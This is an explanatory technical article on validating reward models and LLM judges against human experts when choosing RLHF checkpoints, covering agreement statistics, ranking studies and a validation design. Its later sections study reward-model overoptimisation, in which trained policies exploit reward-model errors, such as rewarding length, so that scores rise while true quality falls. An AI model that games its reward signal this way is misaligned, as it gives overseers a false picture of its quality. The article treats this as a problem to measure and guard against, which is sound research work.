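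Dai and colleagues described the unified models as a quick check and used GPT-4 and human evaluators for more accurate comparisons. From Alpaca to Beaver-v3, helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points according to people and 245 according to GPT-4. Harmlessness rose by 238 and 268 points, respectively. They called the two sets of results almost consistent. Both show large improvements, but the helpfulness figures imply that Beaver-v3 would beat Alpaca 89% of the time according to people and 80% according to GPT-4.

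The quick check's agreement with people is reassuring, but the test was easy. Almost any sensible measure would detect a fall in harmful responses from 53% to 2%, and a developer choosing between two settings of the same run faces much smaller differences. The unified models also learned from the same comparisons as the models used to train the policies. If the crowdworkers shared a mistaken preference, both sets of models could have learned it, and the policy would have scored higher for satisfying it.

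### Reka's prompted judge

Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* that the AI company Reka trained its chatbots with PPO against a reward model from the same model family. For model selection, however, the company used a general language model as the judge. Reka Core, Reka's largest model, received a prompt, a response and a reference answer, and rated the response from 1 to 100. Reka ran these ratings continuously during development and then sent its models to an outside company for blind human evaluation.

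A judge of this kind needs no comparison data. The reference answer can also help it detect a factual mistake in a fluent response, which a reward model may miss. But someone has to supply a good reference answer for every test prompt, and the judge's ratings depend on its instructions and training rather than on the developer's record of what people preferred.

Reka published one direct test of whether a model ranks chatbots as human raters do, using conversations about images. Its Reka Core model scored responses from ten models shortly before the company compiled the human results. Human raters ranked up to four responses to each prompt, and Reka converted their clearer preferences into Elo scores. The two rankings agreed on 44 of 45 pairs, differing only in the order of Claude 3 Opus and Reka Flash, a smaller Reka model. Those two had human Elo scores of 1082 and 1073, which implies a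 win rate of about 51%, so the human order could itself have been due to chance.

Reka Core's ranking showed no sign of the bias a language model might have towards its own responses or those of a closely related model. It placed GPT-4V above itself, as the human raters did. The only difference between the two rankings was that Reka Core placed a competitor's model above Reka Flash.

Nevertheless, the result is weak evidence that the judge can rank neighbouring checkpoints. The ten models came from several companies and ranged from 550 to 1201 Elo, which implies that the best would beat the worst about 98% of the time. Across so wide a range, a judge can get most pairs right without being able to detect small differences. Most of the models also had no connection to Reka's reward model. Because that reward model and the judge came from the same family, they may have shared some weaknesses,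 and a policy that learned to exploit the reward model might also have scored well with the judge.

### Rubrics and expert checks at StepFun

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the developer StepFun, describes a training process in which a reward model is one of several sources of feedback. Where a program can check an answer, as in coding, the program supplies the reward. For open-ended requests, StepFun uses a generative reward model, which generates written reasoning and then a level of confidence that the response is better than a fixed reference response. StepFun converts this confidence into a win rate and uses that as the reward.

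To improve the generative reward model, the team added a second model that lowers the first model's training reward when it reaches the right choice through faulty reasoning. To test this addition, the team trained policies with and without it for 200 steps and compared them on benchmarks. The policy trained with the addition did better on every benchmark, by 0.5% to 3%. A fair comparison of two reward models needs a measure independent of both, such as these benchmarks, because each reward model might give an unfairly high score to the policy trained against it.

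For some evaluations of its finished model, StepFun used language models as judges and had experts set the standard for judging. For a data analysis benchmark, ten practitioners, each with more than 15 years of experience, contributed real business cases. The team turned these into 50 tasks, each with a dataset, a reference analysis and a checklist of about 27 weighted items. A model scored each answer against the checklist, and the team averaged three runs.

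Here the experts do most of their work once, before any evaluation. The same checklist can then grade every checkpoint at little extra cost, and a developer can see which items a checkpoint failed. But a checkpoint gets no credit for a good idea that the checklist's writers didn't anticipate, and no penalty for an unexpected mistake. Fifty tasks are also too few to separate similar models. StepFun's model scored 39.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 39.3%, but the standard error of that 0.3-point gap would be 1.4 points even if the differences on individual tasks had a standard deviation of only 10 points.

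StepFun checked its judges against human experts on another benchmark, made up of 500 requests for advice from sites such as Reddit. For each request, human experts refined drafts by three leading models into a reference response. GPT-5.2 then judged usefulness, logic and instruction-following, while Claude Opus 4.5 judged tone. The team reports a "high Pearson correlation" (a measure of how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line) between the judges' scores and those of human experts, but gives no figure.

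A high correlation would not rule out favouritism towards one model. If a judge agreed perfectly with experts about eight models but added five points to every response from a ninth, the correlation across all responses could still be high, but the ninth model's rank would be wrong. The published scores give some reason to check. GPT-5.2 came first on all three qualities for which it was the judge, and on logic it scored 81.9% against 66.5% for the runner-up, though it may have been the most logical model. Claude Opus 4.5 received the lowest score for tone, even though it was the judge. To distinguish favouritism from real ability, a developer would have to compare the judge's average with the experts' average for each model. The same check works for checkpoints and for trained reward models.

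During training, StepFun used a language model to mark each checklist item for long research reports as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The team found that "partially satisfied" often didn't match what experts preferred, so it converted the three marks into two.

Judges can also become outdated. StepFun used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge for MultiChallenge, a public test of long conversations, because OpenAI had found that the older GPT-4o often mis-scored complex responses and made models look worse than they were. Meta had faced a similar problem when its policies moved beyond the data used to train its reward models. A developer who changes judges should rescore the earlier checkpoints' responses, as with a new reward model.

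## How is the reward model's agreement with experts checked?

StepFun reported a correlation between its judges' scores and experts' scores, while Reka compared two rankings of ten chatbots. These are different kinds of agreement, and a reward model can do well on one and badly on another. Pair accuracy measures how often the reward model picks the same response as a person. Calibration measures whether the sizes of its score gaps match the strength of people's preferences. Checkpoint-level agreement measures whether it ranks whole checkpoints in the same order as people do. A developer choosing between checkpoints needs checkpoint-level agreement, but developers usually publish pair accuracy.

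### Pair accuracy and kappa

Suppose an expert and a reward model judge the same 200 pairs of responses and pick the same response in 140 of them. The pair accuracy is 70%. Since guessing would give about 50%, researchers often convert the figure to Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge picks each side. Suppose the observed agreement is 70%. If the expert and the reward model each pick the newer checkpoint's response half the time, p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4. If each picks it 80% of the time, p_e is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and kappa is only 0.06. In that second case, the reward model gives the newer checkpoint the same win rate as the expert does, but its choices barely predict on which prompts the expert preferred the older one.

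Pair accuracy has no fixed pass mark because experts disagree with one another. The natural standard is how often a second expert agrees with the first. In the summarisation study, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a reward model that matched one of them on 73% of those pairs would have done as well as another researcher. On a task where experts agree 90% of the time, 73% would be a poor result.

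The rate at which experts agree with each other is a standard for the reward model, but not quite an upper limit. A model that always gave the answer most experts would give could match a single expert more often than a second expert does, because it would be free of individual experts' lapses and unusual preferences. If experts judge independently and agree 73% of the time, such a model would match one of them between 73% and 84% of the time. The figure is 84% if all pairs are equally hard, and 73% if some pairs are obvious and experts split evenly on the rest.

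The accuracy also depends on where the pairs came from. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test pairs from the earliest chatbot, 70% of pairs collected with rejection sampling, and 67% of pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The team attributed the decline to good responses being hard to tell apart. The 74% figure therefore doesn't apply when choosing between two late checkpoints.

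### Calibration

To check calibration, a developer groups pairs of responses by score gap and counts how often experts chose the higher-scoring response in each group. At a gap of 1 point, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that experts will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the reward model is overconfident at that gap. Meta did a looser version of this test for Llama 2, comparing average scores with ratings on a fixed scale.

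Overconfidence changes the apparent size of a lead more than its direction. The simplest repair is to multiply every score gap by a constant k, chosen to fit the experts' choices. In this example, k is ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, which shrinks the worked example's lead from 0.30 to 0.12, or from 52 Elo points to 21. Multiplying every gap by the same constant doesn't change the order of the checkpoints by mean score. The order can be wrong only if the reward model is miscalibrated differently for different checkpoints, which a calibration plot that pools all the checkpoints can't reveal.

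A reward model's scores are often calibrated over only part of their range. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained small chatbots with several variants of PPO. They compared the preference probability implied by the reward model's scores with each checkpoint's win rate against the starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, a general language model. The two rose together until the implied probability reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, and the relationship weakened above that level. The study used an LLM judge rather than people, but the result suggests that a developer should trust a large lead less than its size implies.

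A reward model can also be well calibrated but nearly useless. If it scores the two responses in almost every pair 0.2 apart, it predicts that experts will prefer the higher-scoring one 55% of the time. If they do, the model is perfectly calibrated, but it is only slightly better than chance at picking the response experts prefer.

### Checkpoint-level agreement

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same items. For every pair of checkpoints, the developer asks whether the reward model and the experts put them in the same order, then computes

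τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. Five checkpoints make ten pairs. If the reward model's ranking differs from the experts' only by swapping two neighbours, nine pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 0.8. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, which is 90% in this example. Reka's result of 44 matching pairs out of 45 corresponds to a tau of 0.96.

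Tau gives the same value whether the reward model swaps the best two checkpoints or the worst two, although only the first mistake affects which checkpoint the developer picks. How often experts prefer their own top checkpoint to the reward model's is therefore worth reporting too. Tau is also unreliable for short lists. A random ordering of five checkpoints has about a 4% chance of reaching a tau of 0.8 or more, and with four checkpoints only a perfect match is that unlikely.

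### Why pair accuracy does not settle the ranking

Suppose checkpoint A gives the better response on a share w of prompts. The reward model picks the wrong response on a share e_A of the prompts where A is better, and on a share e_B of those where B is better. The win rate it reports for A is

w × (1 − e_A) + (1 − w) × e_B

If 35% of the reward model's verdicts are wrong regardless of which checkpoint is better, a true win rate of 55% appears as 0.55 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.35, or 51.5%. The better checkpoint still comes out ahead, but its lead over 50% falls from 5 points to 1.5. The number of prompts required grows with the inverse square of the lead, so the developer needs about 11 times as many, or roughly 8,700 instead of 780 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many is still practical when a model does the scoring.

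Errors that favour one checkpoint are more dangerous. Suppose the reward model is wrong on 40% of the prompts where B is better but on only 25% of those where A is better. If A truly wins 45% of the time, it appears to win 0.45 × 0.75 + 0.55 × 0.40, or about 56%. The reward model ranks the worse checkpoint first, and adding prompts only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong win rate. Yet its pair accuracy is about 67%, higher than the 65% for the reward model that ranked the checkpoints correctly.

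Even a small difference between e_A and e_B matters when checkpoints are close. If the error rates are near one third and the true lead is 5 points, a difference of about 3.5 points is enough to hide the lead completely. Measuring a difference that small would take more than 5,000 expert comparisons, while asking the experts directly which checkpoint is better would take about 780. For one close and important choice, it makes no sense to validate the reward model first. Validation is useful when the developer will use the same reward model for many choices, or when the true differences are larger.

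The symmetric calculation can also be too pessimistic, because it treats 35% of verdicts as wrong. A reward model that disagrees with 35% of individual votes may be wrong less often than that, since some votes are careless or reflect one person's taste. A reward model that has learned what most people prefer can be more consistent than any single rater. The evidence on whole chatbots below includes judges of this kind.

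### Expert checks on individual pairs

Bai and colleagues compared the choices of Anthropic researchers, crowdworkers and their reward model on about 320 pairs. The researchers were experts on the intended behaviour, not on the subjects of the conversations. The reward model agreed most with the crowdworkers, whose choices it was trained to predict. But crowdworkers agreed with the researchers about 63% of the time, and the largest reward model did so slightly more often.

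This result is encouraging for replacing crowdworkers with a reward model. Training on many people's choices may average out their individual lapses, so that the reward model predicts the preferences they share. With 320 pairs, however, each agreement rate has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the reward model's slight advantage could be due to chance. The team also suspected that the sample was poor, because the reward model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set. The pairs were also collected before the team showed crowdworkers any policies trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison provides little evidence about late checkpoints.

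The same team also tested its reward models on a set of comparisons written to assess helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best reward model chose the intended response 86% of the time, compared with a mean human score of 75% reported by another research group. But it strongly favored the worse response in three comparisons, all involving honesty. In each, the better response was to admit not knowing the answer, and the worse one was fluent and detailed but misleading.

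In the worst case, a user asked how American presidential elections work. The better response apologised, said it did not know and suggested a web search. The reward model strongly preferred the worse response, a confident account of the Electoral College that gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win. Anthropic's researchers had written both responses, and the team noted that this may have contributed to the error, because the reward model was trained only on text by chatbots.

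Three errors would hardly affect an average, but they all favour the same kind of chatbot. Suppose checkpoint B admits it doesn't know on one prompt in ten where checkpoint A bluffs, and the two are equally good on the rest. Experts who value honesty would prefer B on 55% of prompts, while a reward model that scores every bluff higher would pick B on only 45%. Errors on a tenth of the prompts would therefore reverse the ranking, and a developer would notice them only by checking such prompts separately.

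Fu and colleagues collected expert judgements on responses from many checkpoints of one training run. They sampled 200 comparisons between a response from the policy and a reference response, and two of the paper's authors judged all of them independently. The automatic judge was GPT-5-nano, a general language model from OpenAI, rather than the reward model. It agreed with the two annotators on 75.5% and 75.0% of the examples (kappa 0.451 for both), nearly as often as they agreed with each other (78.0%, kappa 0.527).

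Despite disagreements on about a quarter of the examples, the overall win rates were close. The annotators gave the policy 70.0% and 71.5%, and GPT-5-nano gave it 68.5%. Most of the disagreements cancelled out, as the symmetric calculation assumes. But with 200 examples, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

The study also pooled the examples from all the checkpoints. If GPT-5-nano had put the early checkpoints' win rates 10 points too low and the late ones' 10 points too high, the pooled win rate could still have matched the annotators'. The developer would then have overestimated the progress between checkpoints, and might have picked a later checkpoint than the annotators would have. To test how GPT-5-nano ranked the checkpoints, the annotators would have had to judge enough examples from each one to compute separate win rates.

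### How well reward models rank whole chatbots

The largest test of checkpoint-level agreement used public chatbots. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni et al., 2024), from IBM Research, tested 48 judges. Eight were reward models, and the other 40 were LLM judges, made by prompting ten general language models in four ways each. Each judge scored the responses of 63 chatbots to 500 difficult prompts. The researchers ranked the chatbots by each judge's scores and compared these rankings with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The Arena ranking covered 59 of the chatbots and used about 300,000 votes.

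The reward models' tau ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 when the researchers computed the rankings from pairwise wins with the Bradley-Terry model. The best reward model, with 8 billion parameters, put about 91% of chatbot pairs in the same order as the voters did, and the worst put 81%. The best LLM judge, with 72 billion parameters, reached a tau of 0.83 under its best method of combining scores, about the same as the best reward model.

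LLM judges were much more sensitive to how the researchers used them, and they require a choice of prompt that a trained reward model does not. Mistral Large reached a tau of 0.81 when it rated responses on a scale from "very bad" to "very good", but 0.37 when the researchers used its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the response was good.

The researchers also compared the rankings with accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test in which a judge must pick the better of two responses. Judges that were more accurate on pairs did not always rank chatbots better, which is what one would expect from the error calculations. The researchers suggest that some newer reward models may also be slightly overfitted to RewardBench, since their developers aim for high scores on it.

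*JuStRank* measures a judge's bias towards a particular chatbot as the average difference between the chatbot's win rate according to the judge and according to people. Most judges overrated the chatbot Athene-70B, often putting it first, and underrated a version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. For the best reward model, these biases had a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points across chatbots. Some of that spread is noise in the human win rates, but the spread is large compared with the 5-point lead in the calculations above. Across all 48 judges, those with more bias tended to have a lower tau (correlation −0.56).

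Judges also differed in their tendency to exaggerate the gap between a strong chatbot and a weak one, which Gera and colleagues call decisiveness. They described it with a one-parameter curve. When the parameter, α, is 1, the judge's win rates match people's, and larger values push them towards 0 and 100%. At α = 2, a human win rate of 80% becomes 90%, and one of 55% becomes 57%. All eight reward models exaggerated the gap, with α values from 1.4 to 2.5.

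Decisiveness makes the win rate a worse estimate of how many people would prefer a checkpoint, but it makes the order of checkpoints easier to detect, because larger gaps show up with fewer prompts. More decisive judges tended to have a higher tau. The researchers offer two explanations for why judges are more decisive than human voters, without choosing between them. Human voters differ in their tastes, which pulls their win rates towards 50%, and judges may rely on superficial signs of a strong chatbot. A decisive judge deserves more trust if the first explanation is right, but less if the second is.

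### The preregistered study of 2026

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the common claim that judges can disagree with people on many individual responses and still rank chatbots well. Before collecting the main results, they registered a prediction that the median kappa would be below 0.6 and the median tau above 0.8. Five LLM judges, none of them a reward model, re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine chatbots that users had already voted on. Each judge evaluated every comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

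| Judge | Kappa with users' votes | Tau with users' ranking | Chatbot pairs in the opposite order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

The median kappa, which measures agreement on single responses, was 0.217. The median tau, which measures agreement on rankings, was 0.667, so the prediction about rankings failed. Flash-Lite and Haiku ranked the chatbots almost as the users did, despite low agreement on single responses, but GPT-6 Luna's ranking was very different from the users'. The researchers ran Luna with its reasoning turned off and could not tell whether the low agreement came from the model or from this setting.

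For the two well-aligned judges, averaging verdicts worked better than the symmetric calculation predicts. On 22 of the 23 chatbot pairs where users had a clear preference, 25 verdicts from either judge were enough to identify the users' favourite reliably. Doing the same with user votes took 50 or more on eight of those pairs, so much of these judges' disagreement with single votes probably came from noise in the votes.

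Additional prompts cannot correct the other judges, whose preferences differed systematically from the users'. For example, users ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh out of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to settle on the users' favourite for 6, 8 and 16 of the 23 pairs, respectively.

Han and Kim found that adding a second judge from another company helped detect such a bias only when one of the judges was poor. Luna reached a statistically clear conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs, and 7 of those were right. When the researchers kept only the conclusions Luna shared with Haiku, 7 of 8 were right, but most of the pairs then had no conclusion. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite did not help, because each made only one mistake and it was the same one. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons would be at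 least as likely to share mistakes.

These results call for some caution. The researchers' simulation showed that, with only nine chatbots, purely random errors could produce a tau of 0.667. Tau also cannot reveal the bias, which they found in the win rates by provider. They dropped a sixth judge after seeing part of the results, for what they describe as a logistical reason.

Both studies measured agreement with ordinary users, not experts. Han and Kim suggest that the two larger Claude models may have agreed less with users because the models gave more weight to correctness than to presentation, though they did not test this. If so, experts might have ranked the chatbots more as Opus did. A low or high tau with ordinary users does not guarantee a similar tau with experts.

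### From public chatbots to sibling checkpoints

Ranking unrelated public chatbots is usually easier than ranking sibling checkpoints, which come from the same run or similar runs. The chatbots in *JuStRank*, like Reka's ten, varied so widely in strength that most pairs had an obvious winner, whereas checkpoints saved a few hundred steps apart may differ by one or two percentage points in win rate. A reward model that reached a tau of 0.82 on the public chatbots might do little better than chance on such checkpoints. The lower values in the 2026 study also suggest that similar models are harder to rank, since its nine chatbots were closer in quality.

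Much of the bias that *JuStRank* measured might cancel between checkpoints of the same chatbot, just as a bias against ChatGPT's style would cancel between two versions of Llama 2. The bias doesn't cancel if training has changed the style, for example if a later checkpoint writes longer responses or more often states unsupported claims confidently.

The closest published test on sibling checkpoints is the crowdworker comparison by Bai and colleagues, in which the reward model significantly overestimated how much the policy had improved. This doesn't necessarily mean it ranked the checkpoints in the wrong order, but the team didn't report tau, the rank correlation that would measure how well the orderings agreed.

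### Benchmarks that measure a different ability

A developer could instead choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, but the best-known recent benchmarks weren't designed for comparing checkpoints. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that aims to predict how good a chatbot will become if a developer trains it with a given reward model. It tests reward models on human preferences and on problems with checkable answers. To learn which tests were predictive, the researchers trained chatbots with different reward models and had people compare the results.

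*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy instead of the 50% expected with two responses. The team checked whether high benchmark scores correlated with good results in best-of-N sampling, where the reward model picks one of several responses by the same chatbot, and in PPO training.

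Training and best-of-N sampling both depend on comparing responses from one policy to one prompt. A reward model that adds 0.3 points to every bulleted list would favour a checkpoint that always uses lists over one that never does. But when it selects the best of four responses from the first checkpoint, all four get the extra 0.3 points and the choice is unaffected, so a benchmark based on selection would not detect this bias. Conversely, a reward model too noisy to pick the best of four responses may still rank two checkpoints correctly when its scores are averaged over thousands of prompts.

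Accuracy benchmarks are still useful for rejecting bad evaluators. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) tested reward models from earlier alignment research on a cleaned version of Anthropic's comparison data and found many of them unreliable for both training and evaluation. The paper compares a weak evaluator built on GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, with the stronger Starling-34B, and concludes that more accurate reward models are better substitutes for human preference. A developer who used a ready-made evaluator like the GPT-J one might report progress that a better evaluator would not confirm. Passing an accuracy benchmark is a minimum requirement, and the developer also has to check the reward model on the checkpoints it will rank.

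### A validation design

One direct check is to have experts compare responses from the actual checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint wrote each one. The following design uses illustrative numbers of six checkpoints and 600 comparisons.

1. **Choose the checkpoints.** Take six candidates from a real decision, including some that the reward model would reject. They should include neighbours from one run as well as checkpoints from different runs. Testing only the top-scoring ones would leave the developer unable to see whether the reward model had discarded a better one.
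2. **Write fresh prompts and divide them by topic.** The topics should match real use and give separate space to known weak points, such as questions that the chatbot can't answer.
3. **Score first, then sample.** Six checkpoints make 15 pairs, and 40 comparisons for each pair make 600. Within each topic, sort the possible comparisons into small, medium and large score gaps, and draw from all three groups.
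4. **Hide the origin.** Experts see the prompt and two responses in random order, with no scores or checkpoint names. They should know the subject of the prompts, and they may call a tie.
5. **Measure the experts too.** A second expert judges 200 of the same comparisons independently, which shows how much agreement to expect.
6. **Fix the pass criterion before anyone sees the experts' choices.** Write down the thresholds, the treatment of ties and what will happen after a failure.

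Sampling pairs by score gap ensures that experts see enough close pairs, but the developer must then weight the results by each gap size's share of real pairs. Suppose the reward model agrees with the experts on 52% of pairs with small gaps, 65% with medium gaps and 85% with large gaps. If experts judge equal numbers of each, the plain average is about 67%. If 60% of real pairs have small gaps, 30% medium and 10% large, agreement across real pairs is about 59%. Win rates need the same weighting.

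A reasonable criterion requires the reward model to match the first expert at most 5 percentage points less often than the second expert does, on the 200 comparisons with two experts. The difference will have a standard error of about 4 points, so this test can catch only a clearly inadequate reward model. To check for bias, the developer also compares each checkpoint's win rate according to the reward model with its win rate according to the experts on the same comparisons. Each checkpoint appears in 200 of them, and a discrepancy of more than 10 points for any checkpoint should count as a failure.

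For the ranking, the developer might require that the reward model and the experts disagree on the order of at most two of the 15 checkpoint pairs, which means a tau of at least 0.73. A random ordering would pass less than 3% of the time. But the experts' own ranking is also uncertain. If two checkpoints are nearly equal, even a perfect reward model may order them differently from 40 expert judgements. To gauge how consistent the experts' ranking is, the developer can split their comparisons into two random halves, rank the checkpoints from each half, and compute tau between the two rankings. If the halves barely agree, the checkpoints are too close for this test, and the developer needs either more comparisons or candidates that differ more.

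Each topic also needs its own agreement rate. With 150 comparisons in each of four topics, each rate has a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to detect a reward model that does no better than chance on medical questions but matches experts on the other topics. The developer can then send medical comparisons to doctors and keep using the reward model for the rest. The developer can also use a small set of expert judgements to correct the reward model's estimates statistically, not only to pass or fail it.

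Fixing the criterion beforehand matters because, with several checkpoints, topics and measures to choose from, it is easy to find a favourable result afterwards. Han and Kim froze their prompt, sample, hypotheses and analysis code before requesting the main verdicts, and published the two changes they made later. A company can do the same with a dated internal document. It should also keep the experts' comparisons out of the reward model's training data, at least until it no longer needs them as a test, and repeat the check when it retrains the reward model.

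## Why does agreement break down when a checkpoint was trained on the same reward model?

A reward model that ranks ordinary chatbots well can still misrank checkpoints trained to raise its scores. Every reward model overrates some responses. Training makes the policy produce more high-scoring responses, including overrated ones, and the same reward model then makes the same errors when it evaluates the checkpoint.

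A small example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a reward model can give the worst response the highest score. A model has three possible responses to a prompt. Two have a probability of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4, but it has a superficial feature that raises its score. The score is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times the feature's value, which is 1 for the third response and 0 for the others. The three responses therefore score 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

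Before training, the reward model's errors hardly matter, because when the chatbot gives two different responses, the reward model picks the better one 92% of the time. Training with a KL penalty of strength λ ideally multiplies each response's probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so a smaller λ optimises more strongly for the reward model's score.

| Policy | Share of the rare response | Average score | Average true quality |
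|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Mild optimisation (λ = 0.1) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Strong optimisation (λ = 0.02) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation improves the policy, mostly by making the 0.6 response rarer. Strong optimisation makes it worse than the starting model, yet the reward model ranks it first. When the strongly optimised policy gives two different responses, the reward model scores the worse one higher almost every time. The developer measured the 92% correctly, but on a different policy.

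In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked a language model what is full of holes but still holds water, and kept the response that a small reward model scored highest. The highest-scoring of 10 responses was "A sponge", at 0.23. The highest-scoring of 100 was an answer about a tornado, at 0.90. A much larger reward model, which stood in for human raters, gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34.

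### Why more prompts do not help

A reward model's ordinary errors largely cancel when its scores are averaged over many prompts. But training favours responses partly because the reward model overrates them, so its errors on a trained checkpoint's responses tend to be positive. If these errors average +0.5 for checkpoint A and +0.1 for checkpoint B, A gets an undeserved lead of 0.4 points, or about 70 Elo points, and using more prompts does not remove it.

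Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways in which optimisation can exploit a score, and two of them matter most here. In the milder one, the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing responses by score then selects for both, in proportion to their variances:

true gain = score gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the variances are equal, a checkpoint whose score rose by 2 points improved by only 1. True quality still rises whenever the score does, so checkpoints trained on this reward model stay in the right order as long as the ratio of true improvement to score gain is the same for all of them. But a checkpoint trained another way can be ranked too low. If it improved by 1.4 points by imitating better human-written answers, its score would rise by about 1.4, so the reward model would rank it below the checkpoint that gained 2 points,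 even though it improved more.

The order within a single run can reverse only if the reward model fails on responses unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this kind to explain most of the declines in quality they measured. They had also seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

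### The overoptimisation laws

Measuring these declines would have required a very large number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues simulated the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which served as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores.

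They expressed the gain in gold score, R, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. For best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses, they found

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it learned from. Roughly, α describes how much true quality the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors overtake that gain.

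Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so

peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β × exp(α/β − 1)

The proxy's own score has no such peak. In these experiments it kept rising, roughly in proportion to d.

Suppose that a reinforcement learning run has α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, and that the proxy's score rises by 0.5 for each unit of d. The gold score peaks at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of 20. The developer saves five checkpoints:

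| d | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 64 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 144 | 6.0 | 0.04 |

The checkpoints at d = 4 and d = 8 lie on either side of the peak in gold score. The proxy scores the later one 2 points higher, which implies that people would choose it 88% of the time. Its gold score is 0.22 points lower, which implies 45%. The checkpoint at d = 5, just past the peak, is about as good as the one at d = 4, so choosing it sacrifices almost no quality. When two checkpoints are both past the peak, the proxy always ranks them in the wrong order.

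Kendall's tau between the proxy's ranking and the gold ranking is −0.6 across all five checkpoints but 1 for the first two alone. The reward model is the same in both cases, so agreement early in a run is no evidence of agreement later.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, then ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. The reinforcement learning formula implies an infinitely steep gain at the start, so it can't hold for very small d.

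The larger doubt is whether the gold model's scores match people's judgments. On the question above, it gave an answer about potholes 0.55, more than it gave the sponge answer. A policy could also exploit the difference between the gold model and people, and the experiment can't measure that. Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating to models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. The models they used, all from the GPT-3 family, could not do this.

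### What later work confirmed and qualified

In the clearest later example from real PPO training, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, and evaluated ten checkpoints in one pass through the data. With unmodified PPO, the reward model's score kept increasing while the policy's win rate fell. By the end of the pass, DeepSeek-V3 preferred the policy's response to the starting model's on only 0.37% of prompts in a public benchmark, and the average response was more than twice as long. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest reward-model score would have picked one of the worst. Exploited errors may not be the only reason for the collapse, because Fu and colleagues found that very large rewards also destabilised the training algorithm.

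In the same study, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but increased the win rate. A developer choosing between the two settings by score would have picked the one with the lower win rate.

Overoptimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's win rates as the gold score and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model will score a DPO checkpoint accurately just because the reward model wasn't used in training. If both learned from the same comparisons, they may share the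 same errors.

The 2022 laws left open how the peak depends on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer from a simplified model in which true quality follows a bell curve. The achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation has no more information about people's preferences to draw on.

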